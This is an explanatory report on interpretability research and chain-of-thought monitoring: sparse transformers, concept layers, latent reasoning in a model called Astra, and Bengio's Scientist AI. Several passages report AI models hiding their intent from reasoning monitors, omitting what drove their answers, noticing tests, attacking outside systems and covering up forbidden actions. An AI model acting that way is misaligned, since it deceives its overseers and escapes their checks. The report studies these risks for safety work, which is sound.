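Training uses extra computation and memory because the usual procedure calculates an adjustment for every weight, including those it is about to set to zero, and stores running averages for all of them. Gao and colleagues think these problems can be solved. They tried some of the necessary changes early in the project, but many would have meant restructuring their software in ways that slowed their experiments, so they put the research first. This was a sensible decision for a small team, but it shows how a competency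 trap can begin. Sparse training looks inefficient partly because it has not had the years of engineering that dense training has had.

Some of the inefficiency would probably remain even with the best engineering. Even on a chip designed for sparse models, each weight would need its own route from memory to the circuit that uses it, and the wiring would take up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic circuits. According to the appendix, sparse models therefore cannot match dense ones in efficiency.

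Readable networks may also need more compute for a mathematical reason. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026), a paper on reducing the compute needed for another kind of readable layer, cites an analysis suggesting that superposition is useful for computation. In that analysis, a dense layer of width d can compute with up to about d² features, the separate patterns or concepts that a network represents. A layer 1,000 neurons wide could then handle about a million features, and a network that gave each feature its own neuron would need 1,000 times as many neurons. This is a theoretical maximum, and trained networks may fall far short of it. If they come anywhere near it, networks with one neuron per feature will need much more compute on any hardware.

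In the announcement, leogao considers it unlikely that the method will ever produce frontier models directly. Inventors tend to overrate their own methods, so this pessimism deserves some weight. Sparse training is young and could still improve quickly. But Shah and colleagues reported that better algorithms halve the computation needed every eight months. At that pace, a hundredfold reduction takes about four and a half years, and dense training would also need a hundred times less computation by then. Sparse training would have to improve much faster than dense training to catch up.

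Gao mainly wants to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, from which researchers could learn what to look for in larger models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also proposes extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues first tried this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate internal values between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker on another task. They suggest training the sparse model only on a narrow subject such as deception, which would take far less compute than covering everything a frontier model has learned.

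### How many single weights can people explain?

Gao and colleagues started from tasks they had chosen. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead started from the surviving weights and asked how many have a simple explanation. They switched off one weight at a time, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing them. For example, one weight in OpenAI's sparse model matters at the words "import" and "from".

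They then scored each rule by how much of the weight's effect it captured:

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_on) / (L_off − L_on)

Here L_on is the loss when the weight works normally, L_off is the loss when it is off everywhere, and L_rule is the loss when it is on only where the rule applies. If these were 2.000, 2.010 and 2.001, the rule would recover 90% of the effect. A rule that applied almost everywhere would also score well without explaining anything, so the researchers rejected any rule that covered more than half of the text. They also ran the reverse test, switching the weight on only where the rule does not apply, which should recover very little. A weight passed if its rule recovered at least 75% of the effect and the reverse test recovered at most 25%.

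The table gives the results from the July 2026 preprint. A rule had to work on one fresh sample of text for the middle column, and reliably across ten for the last column.

| Model | Weights explained, one sample | Weights explained, ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

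Different versions of the study report different figures. The version for the machine learning conference ICML, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the one-sample results. The preprint's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models. The ten-sample results are the safest to use, because much of what looked explainable in the dense models depended on which text the researchers chose.

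In Drori's two models, the only ones that share a design, sparsity raised the share of explained weights about sixfold. Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in both sparse models had no reliable explanation. That figure may be too high, because the rules used to explain weights were short Python programs that looked at nearby words and could not express meaning. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight computes, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge.

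Drori warns in the write-up's title that weight-sparse circuits "may be interpretable yet unfaithful", meaning that a tidy circuit might do a task differently from the full model. Gao and colleagues partly concede this. In a stricter test, researchers replace the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other text, instead of with its average. Early results suggested that this test was much harder to pass.

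Another group has trained sparse models with about 416 million weights to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) varied the share of weights set to zero from none to 90%, with three training runs at each level. Even at 90%, a tenth of the weights are nonzero, about 100 times the share in OpenAI's sparsest models. The group's models are about the same size as most of OpenAI's and much less sparse, so they do not show that anyone has overcome OpenAI's difficulty with scale.

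### A layer of named concepts

The company Guide Labs develops interpretable models by keeping the network dense and adding a layer that people can read. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B.

The company first needed a vocabulary. An automatic system extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. The model learned to recognise these concepts as it learned to predict text. Its concept layer sits between the transformer and the final step that chooses words. In outline, the score for a candidate word y is a sum:

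score(y) = Σ a_i × w_i(y) + u(y) + r(y)

Here a_i is the strength of concept i in the current passage, and w_i(y) is how strongly that concept favours the word y. The term u(y) comes from unlabelled patterns that the model learned on its own, and r(y) is whatever the concepts miss. Suppose the word "flour" scores 3.5, of which baking contributes 2.1, shopping 0.5, unlabelled patterns 0.6 and the remainder 0.3. If an engineer switches off the baking concept, the score falls to exactly 1.4. Engineers can correct a model's behaviour this way without retraining it.

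Steerling-8B can also trace an output to similar training data and to the words of the prompt that influenced it. It is a diffusion model, which learns by restoring hidden words. The software can test whether a word in the prompt influenced the output by hiding it in the same way, which gives the model a kind of input that was common in training.

The concept layer makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and, with the same design, would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's. These figures don't include the work of labelling a trillion tokens. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts on performance, because a model with less training should score lower anyway.

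Madsen and colleagues also trained matched models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer slightly reduced performance, but the loss did not grow with scale, and larger models recognised the concepts more accurately and relied on them more. This is the section's most encouraging evidence that models could be made readable without losing much performance, although it comes from the company that makes the product. The approach also still has far to scale. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Steerling-8B took about 6.5 × 10^22 operations to train, and a model trained with 10^26 would take about 1,500 times as many.

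This design shows which concepts pushed the model towards a word, on any subject in the vocabulary, but not how the underlying transformer arrived at those concepts. If the model gave a misleading answer about an investment, the layer might show that the concepts of finance and reassurance were active. But the computation that led it to mislead could have happened earlier, in the ordinary dense transformer, or passed through the unlabelled patterns. Sparse circuits, by contrast, explain the whole computation, but so far only for very simple tasks.

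### Are ordinary models so hard to understand?

Both designs would matter less if people could read ordinary models. Cammarata argued that they mostly can in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and earlier helped establish the opposite view. The best-known evidence for that view was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

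He retrained that network, InceptionV1, at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the retrained version. Engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep networks learn, so the gain in interpretability was a by-product.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (each neuron's positive and negative responses, counted separately) in Qwen3-32B have one main function, and another 7% have two related ones. In a 2023 project he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable even by the most generous measure. He thinks many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because they pick up new triggers by association. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does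 not contain those letters.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. The audits were preliminary, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far the researcher looks into a neuron's weaker responses. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

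*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, provides independent support for part of the argument. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

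That figure depends on the Jacobian lens, the tool they used to read the neurons. The lens estimates which concepts a model represents partway through its computation, and it averages over many positions in the text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to distort the average, and they have since built a more reliable version of the lens.

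Researchers can know what each neuron does and still be far from understanding the whole model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. In one test on a mixture-of-experts model, the researchers kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, and the loss rose by 2.9%. But at 320 neurons per layer, a model with 40 such layers would still use 12,800 neurons to produce one token, while the string-closing circuit has 12 nodes.

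Larger models make this harder. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Cammarata and Hilton may therefore both be roughly right. A researcher could have a good label for nearly every neuron and still not know why thousands of them together produced a particular decision.

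### What interpretability can do now

Imperfect understanding can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text in open models. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that other researchers had trained into a model. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge probably hide it instead.

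On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its old goal of fully explaining neural networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that this has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and Anthropic needs to find out why some have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Work on tools that translate internal activity into ordinary language is progressing well. Anthropic already uses them for some of its monitoring, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

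Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams moved from exploration to exploitation. They had good reasons, since the dangerous behaviour is happening in models that companies already use. But the people best qualified to develop a more readable kind of model now spend more of their time on the present kind. Success in that work would also weaken the case for switching, much as light-water manufacturers kept customers by adopting their rivals' self-cooling designs.

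### The five questions

Sparse models have a clear advantage on tasks such as closing a string, where their circuits are a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models. If Cammarata is even partly right about ordinary models, this advantage is smaller than it seemed in 2025. Nobody has shown that sparse models or concept layers make it easier to detect an unwanted aim, the advantage that would matter most.

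A laboratory could adopt either design and still use transformers and gradient descent, so its staff would keep most of their skills. A concept layer mainly requires labelled text and some changes to training. Sparse training needs new low-level software and perhaps new chips, and even with these its inventors expect it to remain less efficient than ordinary training.

Few customers would pay 100 times as much for a model because researchers could map its circuits. A concept layer has better prospects, because it costs little and lets a developer trace an answer to its sources or correct unwanted behavior without retraining. Buyers might value those features for convenience, but a lower benchmark score could easily outweigh them.

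OpenAI released its sparse models and code, and outside researchers have used them for further studies, so researchers are gaining experience with sparse training as a scientific tool. OpenAI's team is in a similar position to Polaroid's digital researchers, except that Polaroid's group had a working camera and OpenAI's researchers do not think their method is ready for products. Guide Labs is gaining experience with its own model, on a far smaller scale than a frontier laboratory could afford.

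The cost of sparse training is enough to explain why dense models remain dominant, without any competency trap. The concept layer is a better test of whether laboratories are trapped. A frontier laboratory could train two mid-sized models, one with the layer and one without, to see whether the penalty stays small. If it did, and the layer also helped people catch unwanted behaviour, it would be hard to explain a continued refusal to use the layer by cost.

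## Written reasoning that people can read

Sparse circuits and concept layers are deliberate attempts to make a network readable. Today's reasoning models are already partly readable, because they work through hard problems in a chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers. If a later method did the same work in internal numbers that nobody can read, as it might, a laboratory's attachment to the present method would protect the public.

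### Why hard problems pass through text

A transformer sends each token through a fixed stack of layers, and results move only upwards. To use a result from a high layer in a low one, the model has to write it down as a token and read it back. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each step of a puzzle takes 20 of them. The model can do five steps before it has to write something. If the puzzle has 50 steps, each depending on the last, the model must write down at least nine intermediate results.

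*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks. The transformer's design does not force it to keep that memory in plain English, but models first learn from vast amounts of human writing and tend to keep using words as people do. According to a summary of a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025), this tendency is a matter of luck.

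The way models are trained is a second reason to trust their written reasoning. Reinforcement learning for reasoning mostly grades the final answer, so a model isn't directly rewarded for making its reasoning look innocent. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when researchers penalised "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent.

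Laboratories use monitors, usually other language models, to read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models often wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and answers. After several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation in July 2026, investigators worked out what had happened partly from the models' chains of thought, according to Kahn (2026) in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*. OpenAI has said that its monitoring system, which was not running at the time, would probably have caught the attack.

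### What researchers asked of the laboratories

Forty-one researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote the 2025 position paper. They distinguish two reasons why a model might reveal a bad intention in writing. It may need to write to complete the task, or it may simply tend to. Monitoring that depends on need is more robust, because a model can lose a habit without losing any ability. The researchers hope that the worst harms, such as sabotage that requires long planning, are also the ones that need written reasoning.

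Korbak and colleagues name four changes that could end this readability:

- Much more reinforcement learning on final answers could let the text drift away from ordinary English, since nothing in that training rewards clarity.
- Developers could grade the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or politer.
- Pressure could reach the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answers that training grades.
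- New architectures could let models do long reasoning without writing.

They ask developers to create standard tests of readability, publish the results with each release, and weigh those results when deciding what to train and deploy. They suggest that a developer might return to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became less readable during training. They also say that a developer considering an architecture without readable reasoning should think about whether to proceed, and should explain its decision publicly if it releases the model. They do not call for a ban, and they signed the paper as individuals.

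The paper makes no recommendation on whether users should see the reasoning. Publishing it might help people spot problems, but embarrassing passages would tempt companies to train models to write reasoning that looks safe. OpenAI's chief scientist recalls in Pachocki (2026), *An Alien Mind*, that the company had already chosen to hide the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, mainly to protect the reasoning from this pressure. Pachocki calls reading the chain of thought OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work.

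OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models during training, despite its rule against doing so, and concluded that the effects were probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised.

### How a model can reason without writing

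Latent reasoning takes place in a network's internal numbers instead of in words. One design for it is the looped transformer, also called recurrent depth, which works like this:

1. The first layers turn the text so far into lists of numbers, one list for each token.
2. A middle block of layers processes the lists and produces new versions of them.
3. The model feeds the new versions back into the same block, several times over.
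4. The last layers turn the result into the next token.

*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) explains that looping separates the depth of the computation from the size of the model. A model with 10 layers at the start, 20 in the middle block and 10 at the end has to store only 40 layers. If it runs the middle block four times, each token passes through 100 layers.

Each pass through the loop still takes computation, so some of the saving has to come from writing fewer tokens. If an ordinary model needs 10,000 tokens to solve a problem and a looped one needs 5,000, each taking 40% more computation, the total computation falls by 30%. The answer also arrives sooner, because models write their tokens one after another. But the looped model writes down only half as much working. A person checking it might see the first and sixth steps, while the steps between them exist only as numbers inside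 the loop.

A looped model with a limited number of passes still has to write text when a problem is long enough. Coconut, a design from researchers at Meta, removes that limit by passing its internal numbers straight on as the next input where an ordinary model would write a token. It can therefore continue for many steps without producing text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most about 17 bits, whereas the internal state consists of thousands of numbers. According to *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), this lets Coconut explore several branches of a problem and plan better. The paper also reports that Ouro, a looped model developed with researchers at ByteDance, gains about as much from its loops as models gain from written reasoning.

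### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a method for improving OpenAI's forthcoming model would also make it reveal less of its thinking. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) identified the method as recurrent depth. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra can do at most about twice as much sequential computation as GPT-4, a 2023 model, before writing something down, and must still write out long reasoning.

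OpenAI researchers also said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. If so, OpenAI gave up some efficiency so that people could understand its model, and the earlier history of AI methods has no example of a laboratory doing that. But OpenAI has not published how much efficiency it gave up, and it has not categorically confirmed the design. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found no frontier model whose developer had confirmed that it uses latent reasoning.

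Several safety researchers told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since rivals might copy the technique and take it further. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

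OpenAI did report the change in readability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". In the tests, a second model tries to work out what Astra did, and its score combines two rates:

score = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that read only Astra's reasoning scored lower than they had with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of text. Monitors that saw everything also scored lower, while those that saw only actions scored higher. Much of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning that left out evidence, and the gap narrowed when it wrote more.

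Astra can also do far more without any written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task it can complete this way, measured by how long the task takes people, may have grown about tenfold.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests showed that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that at the highest reasoning setting Astra wrote about being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo therefore did not treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Evaluators could discover this problem only because they could read Astra's reasoning, so the decline in readable reasoning is more worrying.

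The table sets out what the three largest laboratories had disclosed by mid-October 2026, largely as Davies and Bearman describe it.

| Laboratory | Readability of recent models | What it has promised or offered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Substantial decrease in Astra | Will not accept decline beyond an unstated limit without new ways to show that alignment holds up |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, but its reasoning still legible | May show outside evaluators the raw reasoning for a specific purpose |
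| Anthropic | Some unfaithful reasoning in all recent models tested, though less in more powerful ones | Would generally seek to share details of a model's architecture if highly relevant to its risks |

None of these commitments forbids latent reasoning. OpenAI also allows other evidence to replace written reasoning, such as monitors that read a model's internal activity. That could be reasonable if the replacement worked, but no one outside the company can tell how far readability could fall before OpenAI's limit applied.

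### How being stuck could help

Laboratories have a lot of practice training models to reason in writing, and they have monitors that read this reasoning and software that produces it quickly. Latent designs cannot yet use all of this expertise and tooling. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* reports that standard reinforcement learning had not substantially improved reasoning in such models, and proposes rewarding the internal steps as a remedy. A laboratory that compared its first attempt at latent reasoning with its best text-based model would probably be disappointed and return to text. Levitt and March described this sequence, but in this case the familiar method is the one people can check.

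Safety work strengthens laboratories' attachment to models that reason in readable text. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If developers are to base such cases on reading the reasoning, leading systems "have to keep looking like LLMs", according to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025). A laboratory that relied on such a case would need new evidence before it could deploy a model that didn't write out its reasoning. Gathering that evidence would make switching harder, though benchmarks wouldn't show the extra work.

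A competency trap protects written reasoning better against a sudden move to reasoning without text than against small steps that each remove a little of it. The protection is weaker when a new design lets laboratories keep more of what they already use. With looped transformers, a laboratory keeps its text, data and chips, so it can add a few loops without much practice. It would have to give up far more to replace written reasoning altogether. The protection is also temporary, because it weakens as researchers publish better ways to train latent models.

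A deliberate agreement could last longer, but each laboratory would have an incentive to break it. Davies and Bearman argue that a developer may hesitate to make sacrifices for readability unless it is confident that its competitors will too. They propose that laboratories regularly disclose five measures, including how legible the reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor. Each measure had already appeared in at least one developer's reports, but no developer had published all five. OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline in readability but still released the model, so disclosure alone may not be enough.

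Staying with written reasoning could also become a mistake. Korbak and colleagues warn that a firm promise to preserve it in its present form might rule out better safety methods. For example, grading the reasoning might teach a model to think more safely, which could be worth some loss of readability. A laboratory whose monitoring team had learned only to read chains of thought might be slow to recognise that the loss was worth accepting.

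### Does the text show what drove the answer?

Readable reasoning helps less if it leaves out the real reasons for an answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it does by adding hints to questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time, so a reader who trusted the text would usually have missed what changed the answer.

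Models can do what these tests require without writing, since using a hint takes little thought. Korbak and colleagues note that such tests cannot distinguish what a model needs to write from what it merely tends to write. Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that do require written reasoning. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 frontier models and argue that models' explanations help people predict how the models will behave. Written reasoning can therefore provide useful warnings even though it is incomplete.

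Recent results make it harder to assume that this will last. In one of OpenAI's medical tests, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Yet its final answers acknowledged the influence more often than its predecessor's had. OpenAI also measures how well a model can control the form and content of its reasoning when instructed to. Forkast reports scores of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

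In March 2026 OpenAI described earlier models' low scores as good news. It found that their control over the text declined with further training after the initial text-prediction stage, but in Astra it rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and a model that can control its text does not necessarily use it to mislead people. But monitoring was safer when models lacked this ability, because nobody had to rely on their good behaviour.

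### Losing readability without changing methods

The argument that lock-in protects safety assumes that reasoning produced by the present method will stay readable. Pachocki's essay gives three reasons why it is becoming less readable, none of which requires a new architecture. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise some of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, better initial training lets them solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

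The last reason is the hardest to avoid. Laboratories judge initial training partly by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of eight is about as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and asks every frontier laboratory to publish its own figures.

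So a laboratory can lose readable reasoning just by getting better at what it already does. Pachocki's proposal for limits based on pretraining loss would slow this decline, because perplexity is another way of expressing that loss.

OpenAI is quite confident that architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Looping could still affect readability in other ways. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment from September 2026 in which deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary reasoning models in one setting.

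Training may also restore some readability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. The reward does not come from a monitor, so the model is not learning to satisfy one. The stage improved monitoring of three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways, and it also helped with models that had not been degraded. If the method works at frontier scale, laboratories could train models to be more readable and would depend less on luck.

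### The five questions

Latent reasoning matches or exceeds written reasoning in some research models, and it may cost less to run. No laboratory has published a comparison at frontier scale, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

Laboratories could quickly learn to use a few loops, because most of the model and its training would stay the same. Fully latent reasoning would take longer, because the reinforcement learning that produced today's reasoning models does not yet work well on it.

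Buyers would favor the less readable method. Businesses already complain about the cost of frontier models, and many users never see the raw reasoning, so they would notice a faster answer but not the missing text. Readability matters more to the developer, which reads the reasoning to find faults and investigate accidents.

Researchers have practised latent reasoning on small open models and on puzzles such as Sudoku, where they can show that a design works with few resources. If the reports about Astra are right, OpenAI has also found a way to practise it in a commercial product that still writes out reasoning.

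Leading models still write out their hardest reasoning, so laboratories still depend on the present method. Astra's results suggest that the method could lose its safety benefit before laboratories stop depending on it.

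## Attempts to build a different kind of AI outside the large laboratories

If the frontier laboratories are stuck with the present method, a newcomer could still develop a better one, as Canon did with its aligner. The main attempt to do this for safety is Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio, a 2018 Turing Award winner. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. Several well-known researchers have also left large laboratories to look for a successor to the present method, but mostly to make AI more capable.

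### A predictor without goals

Bengio blames both stages of today's training for models' dangerous behaviour. Predicting human text teaches a model to imitate people, including their wish to protect themselves and each other. Reinforcement learning then rewards results, which a model can sometimes get in ways nobody wanted. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a system only to estimate how likely statements are to be true. It would work in three stages:

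1. A program relabels the training data. The sentence "the Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person wrote it on a certain date. Only things that people can check, such as proofs, program outputs and measurements, enter as plain facts.
2. A neural network called the predictor learns to explain these records. To explain why somebody wrote that the Earth is flat, it has to estimate the probability that the Earth really is flat. A thousand repetitions of the claim need not raise that probability much if the writers all belong to a group with the same false belief.
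3. Ordinary software puts users' questions to the predictor and decides whether to release the answers.

The predictor aims for the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from its starting assumptions and all the data. For hard questions, a component called the explainer suggests intermediate statements, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. Its answers should then obey the law of total probability:

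P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Here X is the statement, z ranges over the possible explanations, and P(X | z) is the probability of X if z is true. Suppose X is that a drug trial will succeed. The predictor gives the drug a 40% chance of working, and gives the trial an 80% chance of success if the drug works and 10% if it doesn't. Its probability for X should then be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 38%. If it gives 60% when asked directly, its estimates are inconsistent, and training penalises this.

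Today's language models often fail simpler tests than this. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites research in which the probabilities they gave a statement and its opposite did not add up to 100%.

The predictor could also check other AI systems, acting as what LawZero calls a guardrail. Before an AI agent acts, the predictor estimates how likely a particular harm is with and without the action. For example, a guardrail set to block any more than fivefold increase in the probability of harm would stop an action that raises it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. People choose the limit and can make it stricter for worse harms.

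### What it keeps from the present method

| Part | Present method | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer | Transformer, or whatever works best |
| Training procedure | Gradient descent | Gradient descent |
| Raw data | Text, code and other records | The same, with claims labelled as claims |
| What training favours | Predicting text, then scoring well on tasks | Probabilities that fit the data and each other |
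| Reinforcement learning | A major source of recent gains | Not used |
| Output | Text and actions | Probabilities, with the statements behind them |

In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that only the training objective and the handling of data would change, so he expected the cost to be similar. These changes would affect only one of the four levels at which a laboratory could be locked in, the training recipe, which laboratories change often. Their chips and most of their engineers' skills would still be useful.

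Giving up reinforcement learning would be a bigger sacrifice than it appears in the table, because laboratories used it to produce their reasoning models and agents. The safety argument also requires training a model from scratch. A laboratory could spend much less by training an existing model further with the new objective, but Bengio says the mathematical guarantee would then no longer apply.

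The relabelling program is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must do but do not provide a complete algorithm. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers could classify whole databases by source instead of judging each statement.

### The safety argument

The design's main rule is that training may reward a prediction for fitting data already collected, but never for what happens after people act on the prediction. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. Without this rule, a system rewarded for accurate forecasts could earn more reward by making the world easier to predict, or by persuading people to give it more computing power.

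They then try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. In simplified form, their result is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all the networks that random starting values could produce were sorted into groups with similar training error, R would be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous network would be at most one in a billion. If C were a billion instead, the limit would rise to one in a thousand.

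Bengio and colleagues think R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and random errors would hardly ever be coordinated like that. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination.

The multiplication is sound, but nobody has measured either number for a real network. Rarity also doesn't stop training from finding a network, since networks that can write a good essay are extremely rare among random ones and training finds them anyway. The argument accounts for this by comparing only networks with similar error, but it still depends on the assumption that, among equally accurate networks, gradient descent does not tend to find ones with hidden aims. LawZero proposes experiments to test its assumptions, and this one seems the most important.

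LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the argument does not cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. An honest predictor could also miss a danger that its data gave no hint of. The network might also hold beliefs that it cannot express in words, and the explainer would not reveal them.

### Objections and replies

Customers mostly want AI that does things, so a system that only gives probabilities may be of limited use to them. Bengio replies that developers can turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which action is most likely to achieve the user's goal without causing harm. It would learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that models from a year or two earlier knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page,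 and that fixing this took a lot of extra training. Nobody has shown that recorded experience can replace that training.

If a predictor is so easy to turn into an agent, users could also turn it into a dangerous one. Bengio accepts that somebody could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself, and he looks to international agreements to prevent this. Even a well-meaning developer might train an agent that learns which actions the guardrail wrongly allows. To reduce that risk, Bengio would use one network as both agent and guardrail, and avoid pushing the agent's training into areas where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. He believes the mathematics extends to such agents, but the 2026 paper does not prove this.

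Scientist AI may also turn out less capable than ordinary models. It would learn the difference between claims and facts largely from mathematics, programs and scientific measurements. But many important questions concern politics or psychology, where most of the data consists of claims. If the distinction did not carry over to these subjects, the predictor would keep giving probabilities near 50%. Bengio thinks an uncertain system should do that, but a guardrail that always gave such probabilities would have to either block nearly everything or let risky actions through. He expects instead that a system trained to look for causes will handle unfamiliar situations better, though he and his colleagues treat this as an assumption that experiments must check.

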